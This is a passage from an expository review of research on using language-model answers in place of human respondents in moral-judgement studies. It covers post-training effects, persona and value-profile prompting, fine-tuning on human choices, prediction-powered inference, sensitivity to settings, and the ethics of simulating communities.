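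Post-training must have changed which answer each model was most likely to give, as well as narrowing its range of answers. Binz and colleagues found that a model's most likely answer matched people's less often after post-training, which would not have happened if the model had only become surer of the same answer. Such a change would also explain why some models in the study of forum dilemmas so often gave the minority's verdict. However, most of Binz and colleagues' experiments had nothing to do with morality, and the difference was largest in tests of language and reasoning.

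Post-training does not seem to erase a model's grasp of different moral concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal activity of base and post-trained versions of open models such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. It found that the base models already distinguished care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and that post-training altered these distinctions differently in different model families. A model can therefore represent loyalty distinctly and still give it little weight in its verdicts. This is one reason to hope that a suitable prompt could bring out views the model doesn't express by default.

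More capable models may not answer more like people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for all the major developers it examined, larger and more capable models were further from the average answers of a representative sample of American adults. The study used only one human sample and could not establish which stage of training was responsible.

### Why different developers' models agree

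Preference training explains why one model repeats itself, but models from competing companies also resemble one another. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six models 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the set that includes the boy in the queue. Claude, GPT-4, Grok 3 and Mistral all averaged between 2.26 and 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly more lenient at 2.10, and DeepSeek-V3 was harsher at 2.69. The models tended to judge unfairness most severely and disloyalty least severely, though they differed more on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness.

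Eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, also gave broadly similar answers in Neuman, Coleman and Shah's *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025). They stressed fairness, attention to context and avoiding harm. They differed more in how readily they made a choice and in how they weighed rules against outcomes.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested many more models, 39 in all and mostly from 2024, but the results are less clear than they first appear. He asked the models about five questions, such as whether one may withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 sets of answers to all five. The sets varied between rounds, and agreeing more on one question might require agreeing less on another. From these choices, Seror estimated each model's ideal answers,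 and most were close to the middle of the agreement scale.

A model that picked at random would probably also seem to prefer neutral answers. Seror tested for this by comparing each model's consistency with that of simulated random choosers. Only nine of the 39 models passed, meaning they were more consistent than 90% of the random choosers, and about four would have passed by luck if all had chosen at random. The limited choices may have made some consistent models fail, but the clustering around neutral answers is still weak evidence of a shared morality.

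Seror took the seven models that passed a stricter version of the test, mixed their choices together 500 times, and each time sorted the models into groups whose choices a single set of preferences could explain. Two models landed in the same group between 24% and 48% of the time, depending on the pair. He sees this as a sign that the models share a common core but also have real differences, and suggests that the core comes from regularities in the training text.

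That explanation is plausible, since developers train their models on much the same websites and books, where the same famous dilemmas appear with the same commentary. Shared text alone would make models similar, but each model's answers would still vary because the text contains disagreement. If developers then reward similar qualities, such as caution and concern about harm, their models will lose the same minority answers. Neuman and colleagues consider both influences likely but could not separate them because companies don't publish enough about how they train their models.

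### Uniformity that comes from the question

Some of the agreement between runs comes from the answer format. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' verdicts could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". If a model favours one label, it will lean towards that label in every run that uses it, and the resulting agreement looks like a firm moral conviction.

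The leaning towards "no" mentioned earlier works in the same way. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), and GPT-4o was the only exception they found. According to PsyPost, both this leaning and the models' preference for inaction persisted in more natural, everyday dilemmas.

Researchers often average over several wordings to cancel such biases, but this can create false disagreement. If a model always answers "no", averaging over opposite wordings gives an even split between reporting a colleague and keeping quiet. That split looks like a divided public but contains no information about what anybody thinks. Averaging gives a fairer estimate of which option the model favours, but variation between wordings should not count as variation between people.

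Testing a model with a fixed list of answers can also miss views that it is still able to express. Dierking and colleagues found that, at some stages of training, models no longer picked the opposing answer from a list when told to, but could still argue for it in their own words. With further training, they lost that ability too.

### Asking the model to be somebody else

The most common way to try to restore variety is to prompt the model with a persona. This may achieve little if training has already made one answer very likely. Suppose the odds that a model will call queue-jumping acceptable are 1 to 82. A persona that doubles those odds raises the share of "acceptable" answers only from 1.2% to 2.4%. A persona would have to shift the odds far more than this to noticeably change the count of verdicts.

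Russo and colleagues gave models personas based on Reddit commenters, but the models came no closer to people than the best models did without a persona. This was true even when the personas included a political leaning, which the researchers inferred from the other Reddit communities where the commenters had posted.

Binz and colleagues tested whether personal details help predict the behaviour of the person they describe. Before each participant's record, they inserted a short imaginary interview giving details such as age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results. The details made practically no difference (Cohen's d from −0.02 to 0.02). They helped no more in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where a participant's age should have been useful.

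Persona prompts can also misrepresent the groups they name. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' answers with those of people from the groups being imitated. For some groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating a member than like actual members. Their answers also varied less than the group's own. So a hundred runs prompted to answer as elderly women may differ somewhat from runs prompted to answer as young men, but miss most of the disagreement among elderly women.

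Often, most of the variation in moral judgements is among people with the same demographic profile. Two 70-year-old women from the same town may disagree about whether to forgive a dishonest friend because a business partner once cheated one of them, and a list of demographic facts would not include that. To give a model this kind of detail, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and put a person's full interview transcript into the prompt whenever the model had to answer as that person.

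On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, these simulated people matched the real people's answers 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers, her simulation would match about 68% of her answers. Simulations based on demographic details alone did worse.

The interview method has produced the most promising result for anyone who wants to simulate particular people, but it was tested on a survey of attitudes rather than on moral vignettes. Someone who has talked for two hours about her family, work and politics has already revealed much of what a social survey covers, but she may have said nothing that bears on whether a kidney should go to the heavier drinker or the older patient. The method also requires interviewing the real people first, so it saves effort only if researchers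 later ask the simulations many more questions.

### Asking what people do, or which principle to follow

A model that is asked for a moral verdict may state what it treats as the right answer even if it has information about how people differ. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested whether a different question would bring that information out. In its scenarios, somebody witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The offences range from minor to critical. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered three versions of the question:

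| Question | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | above 90% |
| Do you report it? | above 90% |
| Do people report it? | about 50% |

The relationship between witness and culprit also affected the models' answers much more when the question was what people would do. The closer the two were, the more often the models predicted that the witness would stay silent, and the more their explanations mentioned loyalty. In one case, a witness sees her best friend breaking into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend, but predicted that people would not, because they would be torn between the law and the friendship.

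The 50% is an average over all the scenarios, so it doesn't show that the models were divided about any one of them. A model would also average 50% if it always predicted that people would report strangers and acquaintances but not friends and relatives. What people do can also differ from what they judge right. Many people who would protect a brother think they ought to report him, and a study of moral judgement has to measure that belief.

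The human evidence doesn't establish how accurate the predictions were. Four annotators judged whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported, but the models had predicted whether people *do* report it. The models' figures differed from the annotators' by 23 percentage points on average, although they ordered the cases in much the same way. It might be better to ask a proxy what percentage of people would call reporting right, because a researcher could check the answer against a survey with exactly that wording.

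Researchers can also tell a model which moral principle to use. The economist Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, presents a study in which Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim gave models the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. Without special instructions, GPT models differed markedly from human participants. The researchers then instructed models to decide by duties, or to balance duties against consequences. The results varied from one model to another:

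- GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide.
- GPT-4 chose the best overall outcome and practically ignored an instruction to decide by duty.
- o3-mini followed the duty instruction faithfully but would not balance duties against consequences.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most responsive to instructions, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo kept a strong preference for the best outcome.

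Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human participants. Engel and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions can't yet make models' advice fully match what the population believes.

Giving a model an instruction to judge by duty would not reproduce human disagreement, even if the model always followed it, because every run would then give the duty-based verdict. To imitate a public in which 60% decide by duty and 40% by consequences, a researcher would have to give each instruction to the matching share of runs. This requires a human survey to supply the shares and a model that can follow both instructions, and one-sided training can damage that ability.

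### Borrowing the mix of values from people

Russo and colleagues built a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling on this idea. Instead of two principles, it uses the 60 values they had found in the rationales of forum members and models. They first counted how often people mentioned each value across all the dilemmas. Then they estimated a separate mix of values for each topic, because people discussing money mention different values from people discussing weddings.

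For this step they used a Dirichlet distribution, in which every draw is a set of shares that add up to one. The overall counts set its average, and a number called α controls how far a topic may depart from that average. Autonomy, for example, made up 5.5% of people's mentions overall. With α at 10, its share within a topic has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With α at 50, this falls to about 3 points, so all topics look much alike. With α at 1, it is about 16 points, and the mixes become erratic.

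For each human verdict on a dilemma, the program drew a profile from the topic's mix, such as a strong weight on family and smaller weights on responsibility and honesty. The prompt required the model to judge entirely by that profile. In one run, the model might defend a man who refuses to pay for his brother's studies because he has children to support, and in the next it might condemn him because relatives should help each other. The profile doesn't specify a verdict, so a model could have kept its usual verdict and changed only its reasons.

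The verdicts moved closer to people's. The average difference from people's shares fell from 22 percentage points, for the ten models combined, to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as an improvement of 64.3%. A second group of 32 people would have differed by about as much. On the most divided dilemmas, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. A coin flip would also be off by about 5 points there, but by far more on the dilemmas where people agree, so the low overall average is more impressive.

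The detail of the profiles seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the 60 values with six broad moral categories, such as care and fairness, the method did no better than the earlier ones. The difference from people also depended on α. It was 18 points with α at 1, 8 with α at 10 and 14 with α at 50. Since 10 was the best of the five settings they tried on these dilemmas, the 8 may slightly understate the difference. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build their list of values, the method reduced the difference from 24 points to 11, which is a safer guide to how it would do on new cases from the same forum.

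The models' rationales also became more varied. The ten values they cited most often made up 51% of all mentions, down from 82%. The figure for people was 35%. This is less surprising than the change in verdicts, because the prompt supplied the values.

The method's main limit is that it needs thousands of human rationales on similar topics. A researcher with a large collection of judgements about family quarrels could use it to estimate how people would split on a new one. For an unfamiliar subject, or a population that doesn't write on Reddit, someone would first have to collect rationales from people. The method also simulates a group's judgements but not its individual members, because the program draws new values for each run and no simulated person keeps the same outlook from one dilemma to the next.

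### Training on people's own answers

The remaining remedies change the model itself. Text-prediction training, unlike training on rewards, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word. Suppose 70 of 100 people give a kidney to patient A and 30 to patient B. If the model learns from all 100 choices, its average penalty is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.7. If a developer keeps only the majority's choice as the correct answer, the penalty is lowest at a probability of 1. The same training method can therefore preserve disagreement or remove it, depending on which answers the training set includes.

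Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people about which patient should get a kidney. They then tested how often the models correctly predicted each person's next ten choices. In one version, people had to pick a patient, and in the other they could also flip a coin. The table also includes two much simpler programs trained on the same choices: a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

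| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | With coin, before | With coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network | | 77% | | 67% |
| Decision tree | | 78% | | 64% |

All four language models improved considerably and learned some of the group's broad preferences, such as favouring the lighter drinker. But the best, Qwen 3 14B, only matched programs that use no knowledge of language or morality. A language model adds little when the choices are described by three numbers per patient, though it might add more when the cases are stories that a decision tree can't process.

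Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned the spread of human answers. If 70% of people choose patient A and the rest choose B, a model that always chooses A will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that chooses A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, as people do, will match only 58% of the time. Selecting models by accuracy therefore tends to favour the one that always gives the majority answer.

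The models also had difficulty predicting when people would be undecided. Before training, none of the four models ever flipped the coin. Afterwards they flipped it fairly often, but they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which a person had flipped it. In more than 60% of the cases where a model flipped the coin, the person had picked a patient. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were not told which of the 132 people they were predicting, and people flip the coin for different reasons.

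Broader training on human behaviour may carry over to new tasks. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, had reacted to reworded moral vignettes hardly better than the Llama model it came from. In tests by Binz and colleagues, however, it predicted people better on experiments outside its training, with an average gain of 0.28 in Cohen's d, which is larger than the average loss they found from ordinary post-training. So post-training doesn't have to make a model less like people if the model learns to reproduce people's actual answers.

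Dierking and colleagues propose changing the reward formula instead. They add a second penalty, which grows as the model's mix of viewpoints departs from a target mix that the developer chooses. The best solution is then a compromise between the ordinary result of training and the target. If *a* is the weight of the new penalty divided by the combined weight of the new penalty and the old one for drifting, the new odds are

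trained odds^(1 − a) × target odds^a

In the queue example, the trained model's odds of answering "wrong" were 82 to 1, while a 60 to 40 target has odds of 1.5 to 1. The model would still answer "wrong" about 92% of the time with *a* at 0.5, and 69% with *a* at 0.9. For each verdict, the model keeps the wording that ordinary training favours, so in theory it can stay as fluent and polite as before.

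In a small trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the mix of viewpoints on one cultural dimension closer to its target while the reward pushed another dimension to one side. But the working version measures the mix over all the relevant questions together, because estimating it for each question would take many more samples. A model could then meet a target of 60 to 40 by always taking one side on six questions out of ten and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues think matching the overall mix is the more natural goal for an assistant, whose users mostly ask a question once. It would be useless for a simulated survey, since every question would still get a unanimous answer. A researcher would need a separate target for every vignette, and for a new vignette that target is what the survey was meant to find out.

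## When may a study use model answers in place of people's?

The methods that make a model's answers vary as people's do all need human answers, for setup or checking. Other uses of model answers also need human data, but the amount varies widely. A researcher who drafts a questionnaire with a model's help needs hardly any, because people will answer the questionnaire anyway. Publishing a model's answers as the moral view of a community requires more evidence than anybody has collected, and some critics would object even if the answers were accurate.

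### Six uses, from the least demanding to the most

Drafting is the safest use. A model can suggest twenty versions of the scene in the queue, point out an ambiguous word, or flag that the scale has no option for "it depends", and the researcher can discard any bad suggestions. It can also produce made-up data under several assumptions about the size of an effect and the spread of answers, so that the researcher can check whether the planned analysis would detect the effect. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman (2025) recommends this use, which does not require the made-up data to resemble people's answers.

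Piloting is riskier, because researchers may use the model's answers to reject vignettes before people see them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment described earlier, in which small changes of wording reversed the meaning of an act. In one vignette, somebody closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. People's average rating was −2.36 for this version and 1.22 when the neighbour was replaced by an elderly mosquito. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were −3.47 and −3.28, so a researcher using it to look for harmless acts would have discarded the mosquito version. An inexpensive check is to show people a random sample of the rejected vignettes along with the chosen ones and count the model's mistakes.

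To *predict average ratings*, a researcher needs people from the population being studied to rate a random sample of the study's vignettes. If the study compares groups, a small average error is not enough. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people condemn an act, but a model predicts 65% and 35%. If the groups are the same size, the model's overall average is exactly right, but it shows a gap of 30 points instead of 20. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

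*Estimating public disagreement* requires knowing what share of people give each verdict on each vignette, and the test of the model has to include vignettes that divide people. This takes far more respondents than checking averages across a whole set of vignettes. A share near one half has a standard error of nine percentage points with 30 people per vignette, and five with 100. The model should also do better than a coin flip and a program that always gives the majority's verdict. Few models have done so with ordinary prompts. Dynamic Moral Profiling did much better on forum dilemmas, but researchers have to test it on any other population they want to use it for.

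A study that simulates *a group that deliberates* also has to model how members influence one another. The human data should come from real discussions in which people gave their verdicts privately before and after. The study should compare the simulated and real groups on who changed their verdict, in which direction, and how often the group stayed divided. Each discussion counts as one observation, so ten groups of twelve people provide ten observations, not 120.

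Too little variety in the starting opinions can spoil a simulated deliberation. If 30% of people think it wrong to break a promise to a friend, a random group of twelve will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If only 2% of a model's runs call it wrong, 78% of groups of twelve runs will have no objector and so nothing to argue about. The deliberation may also be too consistent. *Moral Intuitions and Moral Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that ChatGPT could guess the most popular positions on moral dilemmas, but that its texts did not fully reflect human decision-making "with all its contradictions".

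*Speaking for a named person or community* is the most demanding use. For a person, the test is how well the model predicts her answers to new questions, compared with how consistently she answers the same questions twice. The interview-based simulations described earlier reached 85% of people's own consistency on social attitudes. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar project with 2,058 people that reached 88% on experiments in behavioural economics. These are averages over many people and questions, so a hospital can't use them to determine whether a simulation is right about one unconscious patient's view of one treatment.

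To compare a model's answers with a community's, a study needs answers from enough members to show how they disagree. Such data are scarcest for the communities that researchers would most like to simulate. Hullman and colleagues report that predictions can be less accurate for historically disadvantaged groups and older people. Abdurahman and colleagues warn that high correlations between models and people weaken in samples that are less Western, educated and rich.

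### Combining a few people with many model answers

Researchers can ask people about some vignettes, ask a model about many more, and use the human answers to correct the model's. Statisticians now call this prediction-powered inference (PPI), but *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the basic formula since the 1970s. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapts the method to social science. In this design, human answers remain the standard, and model answers count only as potentially useful extra information.

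Suppose a researcher wants the average rating that people would give across a large pool of vignettes. People rate *n* vignettes drawn at random from the pool, and a model rates the same *n* and another *N*. The estimate is

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F̄ − f̄)

where Ȳ is the average human rating of the *n* vignettes, f̄ is the model's average rating of the same vignettes, F̄ is its average rating of the other *N*, and λ is a weight. If people's average is 0.3, the model's averages are 0.5 and 0.2, and λ is 1, the estimate is 0.3 + (0.2 − 0.5) = 0. The model's ratings suggest that the vignettes people saw were kinder than the rest of the pool, so the formula lowers the human average. A model that rates every vignette a point too high does no harm, because the extra point appears in both of its averages and cancels out.

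Let σ be the standard deviation of the human ratings across vignettes, s that of the model's ratings, and r the correlation between the two. The two sets of vignettes are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

σ²/n + λ²s²(1/N + 1/n) − 2λrσs/n

This is smallest when λ = (rσ/s) × N/(n + N). If the model stretches its ratings to twice the human spread, the formula therefore halves its weight. With the best weight, the variance becomes

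(σ²/n) × (1 − r²N/(n + N))

As *N* grows, the last fraction approaches 1, and the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, approaches (σ/√n) × √(1 − r²). The first factor is the standard error from the human ratings alone, so using the model's answers multiplies that error by √(1 − r²). If the model's answers are uncorrelated with the human ratings, r and the best weight are both zero, and the estimate is just the human average. *PPI++* (2023) introduced this adjustable weight so that a poor model would not make the estimate worse than human data alone.

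The table uses two example correlations from Schröder and colleagues: 0.99 for the high correlations they found on familiar vignettes, and 0.53 for the lower ones they found after rewording. It assumes that people rate 100 vignettes, with a standard deviation of 2 in their ratings.

| Extra vignettes rated by the model | Standard error, r = 0.99 | Standard error, r = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.200 |
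| 100 | 0.143 | 0.185 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.173 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| No limit | 0.028 | 0.170 |

With unlimited model answers, 14% of the original error remains when the correlation between model and human answers is 0.99, and 85% remains when it is 0.53. For planning a study, Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate that the number of human answers needed falls by a fraction of about r², where r is that correlation. This would be a 98% reduction at 0.99 and a 28% reduction at 0.53. The method therefore removes most of the need for human answers on familiar vignettes, which people have often rated already, and much less of it on new ones.

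### Why the gain nearly disappears within one vignette

A survey about a single vignette uses the same formula, but *n* now counts real people and *N* counts simulated ones. The relevant correlation is between each person's rating and the rating the model gives when prompted as that person. If the model always gives the same answer, F̄ equals f̄ and the correction is zero, so simulated respondents add no information, however many there are.

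Making the answers vary does not help unless the variation follows real differences between people. Raising the temperature produces different ratings, but they have no connection with who is answering, so the correlation stays at zero. Even a model that reproduced the public's mix of verdicts perfectly would add nothing here if it assigned them to personas at random. (Model B in the invented example at the beginning, which gave the lenient respondent the harshest rating, would be very useful. Its correlation is −1, and a negative weight would turn all its answers the right way round.)

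The evidence from moral dilemmas suggests that models are poor at predicting which people will give which answers. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions, the combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. If 70% of 400 people in a survey call an act acceptable, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points. A model with a correlation of 0.35 could reduce it only to 4.2, however many simulated respondents the researcher added.

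Because model predictions cost so little, even a small gain in precision can justify buying them. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works through an example with a $5,000 budget, where human answers cost $5 each and predictions cost one cent. Spending it all on people buys 1,000 answers. The package instead recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated respondents, each with two predictions. This cuts the standard error from 0.060 to 0.043, about what 1,900 people would give. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example's data themselves, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At a correlation of 0.35, a similar budget would be worth about 1,100 people.

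Researchers can also use model predictions in randomised experiments without simulating any respondents. The model predicts each real participant's answer, and the researcher uses these predictions to adjust for chance differences between the groups, such as when one group happens to get most of the people the model expected to be harsh. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a method of this kind that keeps the estimated effect unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

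The combined estimate is only as good as its assumptions:

- **The same pool.** The vignettes or people with human answers must be a random sample of the pool to which the estimate applies. If people rate published vignettes and the model rates new ones, the correction measures the model's error in the wrong place.
- **The same procedure.** The model version, prompt and settings must be identical for both sets of answers.
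- **No peeking.** The model must not have learned from the human answers in the study. If the researcher uses those answers to choose the weight, one half of the data should set the weight for the other half.
- **Enough people.** The formulas describe large samples. With 20 human answers, the estimated correction may be far off.

The corrected estimate still applies only to the population that the human sample represents. If the people all come from an American online panel, the estimate is about the kind of Americans who join online panels.

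### How much depends on the settings

A researcher who simulates respondents has to choose a model, a temperature, a persona and a way of asking, usually without a strong reason for any of these choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much these choices change the results. Cummins simulated 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and the other about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He used nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning, three amounts of personal detail, and three ways of dividing the questions between prompts. That made 252 combinations, most of which a reviewer would have accepted.

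Among the people, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. Among the simulated respondents, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the combination. Somebody who wanted to show that belief in a just world goes with racial preference, or that it goes with the opposite, could have found settings for either. The closest result was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1. With nothing but the temperature changed, the same model gave very different answers:

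| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the questionnaires | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Settings that did well in one respect often did badly in another. For example, those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the questionnaires. A researcher therefore can't rely on one configuration for every purpose.

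The range looks less alarming when compared with the variation in the human data. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and a simulation's correlation typically differed from a half's by 0.26. An average configuration was therefore about as informative as a very small second sample of some 42 people. But a researcher can easily try 252 configurations and report one, whereas recruiting 252 human samples would be prohibitively expensive.

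Cummins's second study re-examined a well-known paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to predict missing answers in an American election survey. They tested whether the simulated answers were related to one another in the same way as people's answers, and the match between the two patterns was 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations of newer models on 500 of the respondents. Only 53 configurations gave enough usable answers, and their matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best was GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5, which had done rather poorly in the first study.

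These were attitude surveys, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. The newer models were not clearly better than the older ones, but nobody has published the same exercise using moral vignettes and models from late 2026.

### Safeguards that follow

As a safeguard, Cummins recommends that before they see the results, researchers write down the purpose of the simulation, the human data they will compare it with, and the measure of success, preferably in a public registry. The registered plan for *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, for example, sets 40 model runs for each combination of persona and condition, allows another 40 only if a stated rule is met, and describes a human comparison with 100 to 150 participants.

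If human data are available, the researcher can choose settings on one half of the data and test them on the other. The half used to choose them has to be large enough. In Cummins's first study, the best settings missed the human correlation by only 0.003 in that half, but by 0.38 in the other. In the second study, with 250 people in each half, the chosen settings' match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

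Where no setting is clearly right, the study should run several models and wordings and report every result. Some wordings should reverse the question, because a model's tendency to answer "no" will otherwise look like a moral view. The range of results across models shows how much the conclusion depends on the researcher's choices, but it is not a confidence interval for public opinion, since all the models may share the same error.

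Some of the vignettes should be new. Hullman and colleagues cite a review that found only one of 53 studies comparing models with human participants had tested predictions on novel scenarios. For *SIMULATED SUBJECTS, REAL RESPONSES*, Karatuna wrote seven new dilemmas and gave them to 514 people and to a ChatGPT-based copy of each person. The copies reproduced some aspects of the people's decisions but missed nuances. New wording alone is a weak test if the moral question is familiar, so a good set would also include pairs like the neighbour and the mosquito, in which changing one word should change the verdict.

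Readers need the full prompts, the temperature, the number of runs, and every raw answer. They also need the exact model version and date, because developers update models without renaming them. Refusals should be reported too, since a study that drops them without saying so describes only the simulated people for whom the model gave answers. In Cummins's second study, the number of simulated people with complete answers ranged from none to all 500.

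### The case from large-scale forecasts

Supporters can point to a study that went beyond matching old ratings. As Cummins describes it, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on representative national samples. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were, on average, at least as accurate as people's forecasts. Of the 53 studies in the review, only this one had tested novel scenarios, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's success. Social scientists already choose between possible experiments by guessing which will work. If a model guesses as well as they do, ignoring it wastes money and participants' time. This matters because studies of people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, according to the researcher Jacy Anthis, quoted by Stanford University (2025).

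Predicted effect sizes are less reliable. GPT-4 overestimated them, and so did the models in a larger project by Cui and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues also review. That project covered 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

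Those two rates can make a model useless for screening ideas. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. A model with both rates would confirm 16 of the true ones and 66 of the 80 false ones. About 20% of the confirmed hypotheses would be true, the same proportion as before screening. In practice, a model is somewhat more useful than this, because some of the effects that were not significant in people may exist, and because a researcher can rank hypotheses by the predicted size of the effect instead of by whether it is significant. Significance is a poor filter anyway, since large runs of a model make almost any difference significant. The forecasts therefore support using a model to decide what to test first. They offer less support for skipping the test, especially on moral questions, many of which are sensitive.

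### If validation needs people, why not just ask them?

The most common objection in principle is that researchers must check a proxy against the human data it was meant to spare them from collecting. Schröder and colleagues credit Harding and colleagues with the argument that even if a model matched people in almost every case, researchers would still need human data to resolve the remaining doubt about a new case, and could then use that data instead of the model's answers. Schröder and colleagues want researchers to validate models for every new application.

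One reply is that a check on some vignettes can cover many others. Hullman and colleagues describe a design in which the researcher defines the whole set of cases in advance and has people judge a random sample. The vignette about the boy in the queue would have 5,000 versions with ten relationships to the friend, ten reasons for hurrying, ten lengths of queue and five places. If 30 people judge each of 200 random versions, the study needs 6,000 judgements instead of 150,000. If the model matches the majority on 180 of the 200, the researcher can estimate that it would match on about 85% to 93% of the whole set. This holds even if the model has memorised some versions, because the sample was random.

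A second reply is that the mixed design has no separate validation stage. The study uses the human answers both to estimate the result and to correct the model, so none are wasted.

Both replies depend on having many similar questions. They work for 5,000 versions of a scenario about a queue, but they fail, and the objection is right, when a researcher wants to know how people divide on a single new dilemma. Hullman and colleagues concede much of the objection even for mixed designs, since a human sample large enough to estimate a model's errors may already be large enough to answer the question. In the studies they review, simulated answers increased the effective size of the human sample by only about 13% or 14%.

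### A claim to be asked

Another objection is that even a perfectly accurate model can't give people a say in a decision. Suppose a hospital wants a rule for allocating kidneys, and a simulation predicts exactly what its patients would say. If the hospital doesn't ask them, the patients lose the chance to reject the question, change their minds after hearing from one another, or later remind the hospital what they told it. Similarly, a flawless election forecast would not entitle a government to cancel the vote, because voting gives people a say as well as revealing what they want.

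The objection is stronger for groups that researchers seldom reach. Cummins warns that simulating them could create an "illusion of representation" while speaking over them. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, makes the related demand that anybody who hands judgements to a language model keep control of the knowledge behind a decision, judge independently, and be able to justify the result and take responsibility for it. A hospital that had only simulated its patients could not say which patients its rule was based on.

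Defenders of simulation can answer that most research on moral judgement does not consult anybody in this sense. Volunteers who rate a queue-jumper's behaviour in a vignette gain no say in how real queues are run, and nobody is wronged if a model rates a draft of the vignette first. People have a claim to be asked when the answers will help decide something that affects them. This claim is therefore a strong objection to simulating a community to settle a policy, but hardly an objection to using a model in a pilot study.

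Supporters of using model answers can also argue that committees often write rules without asking the people affected, because a survey costs too much or would distress them, as it might survivors of abuse. A simulation could alert such a committee to an objection it had overlooked. But it also gives the committee an excuse not to ask people, and survivors may prefer to decide for themselves whether a question is too painful. A workable rule would let the committee use a simulation to add questions to the list it puts to people, but never to remove one.
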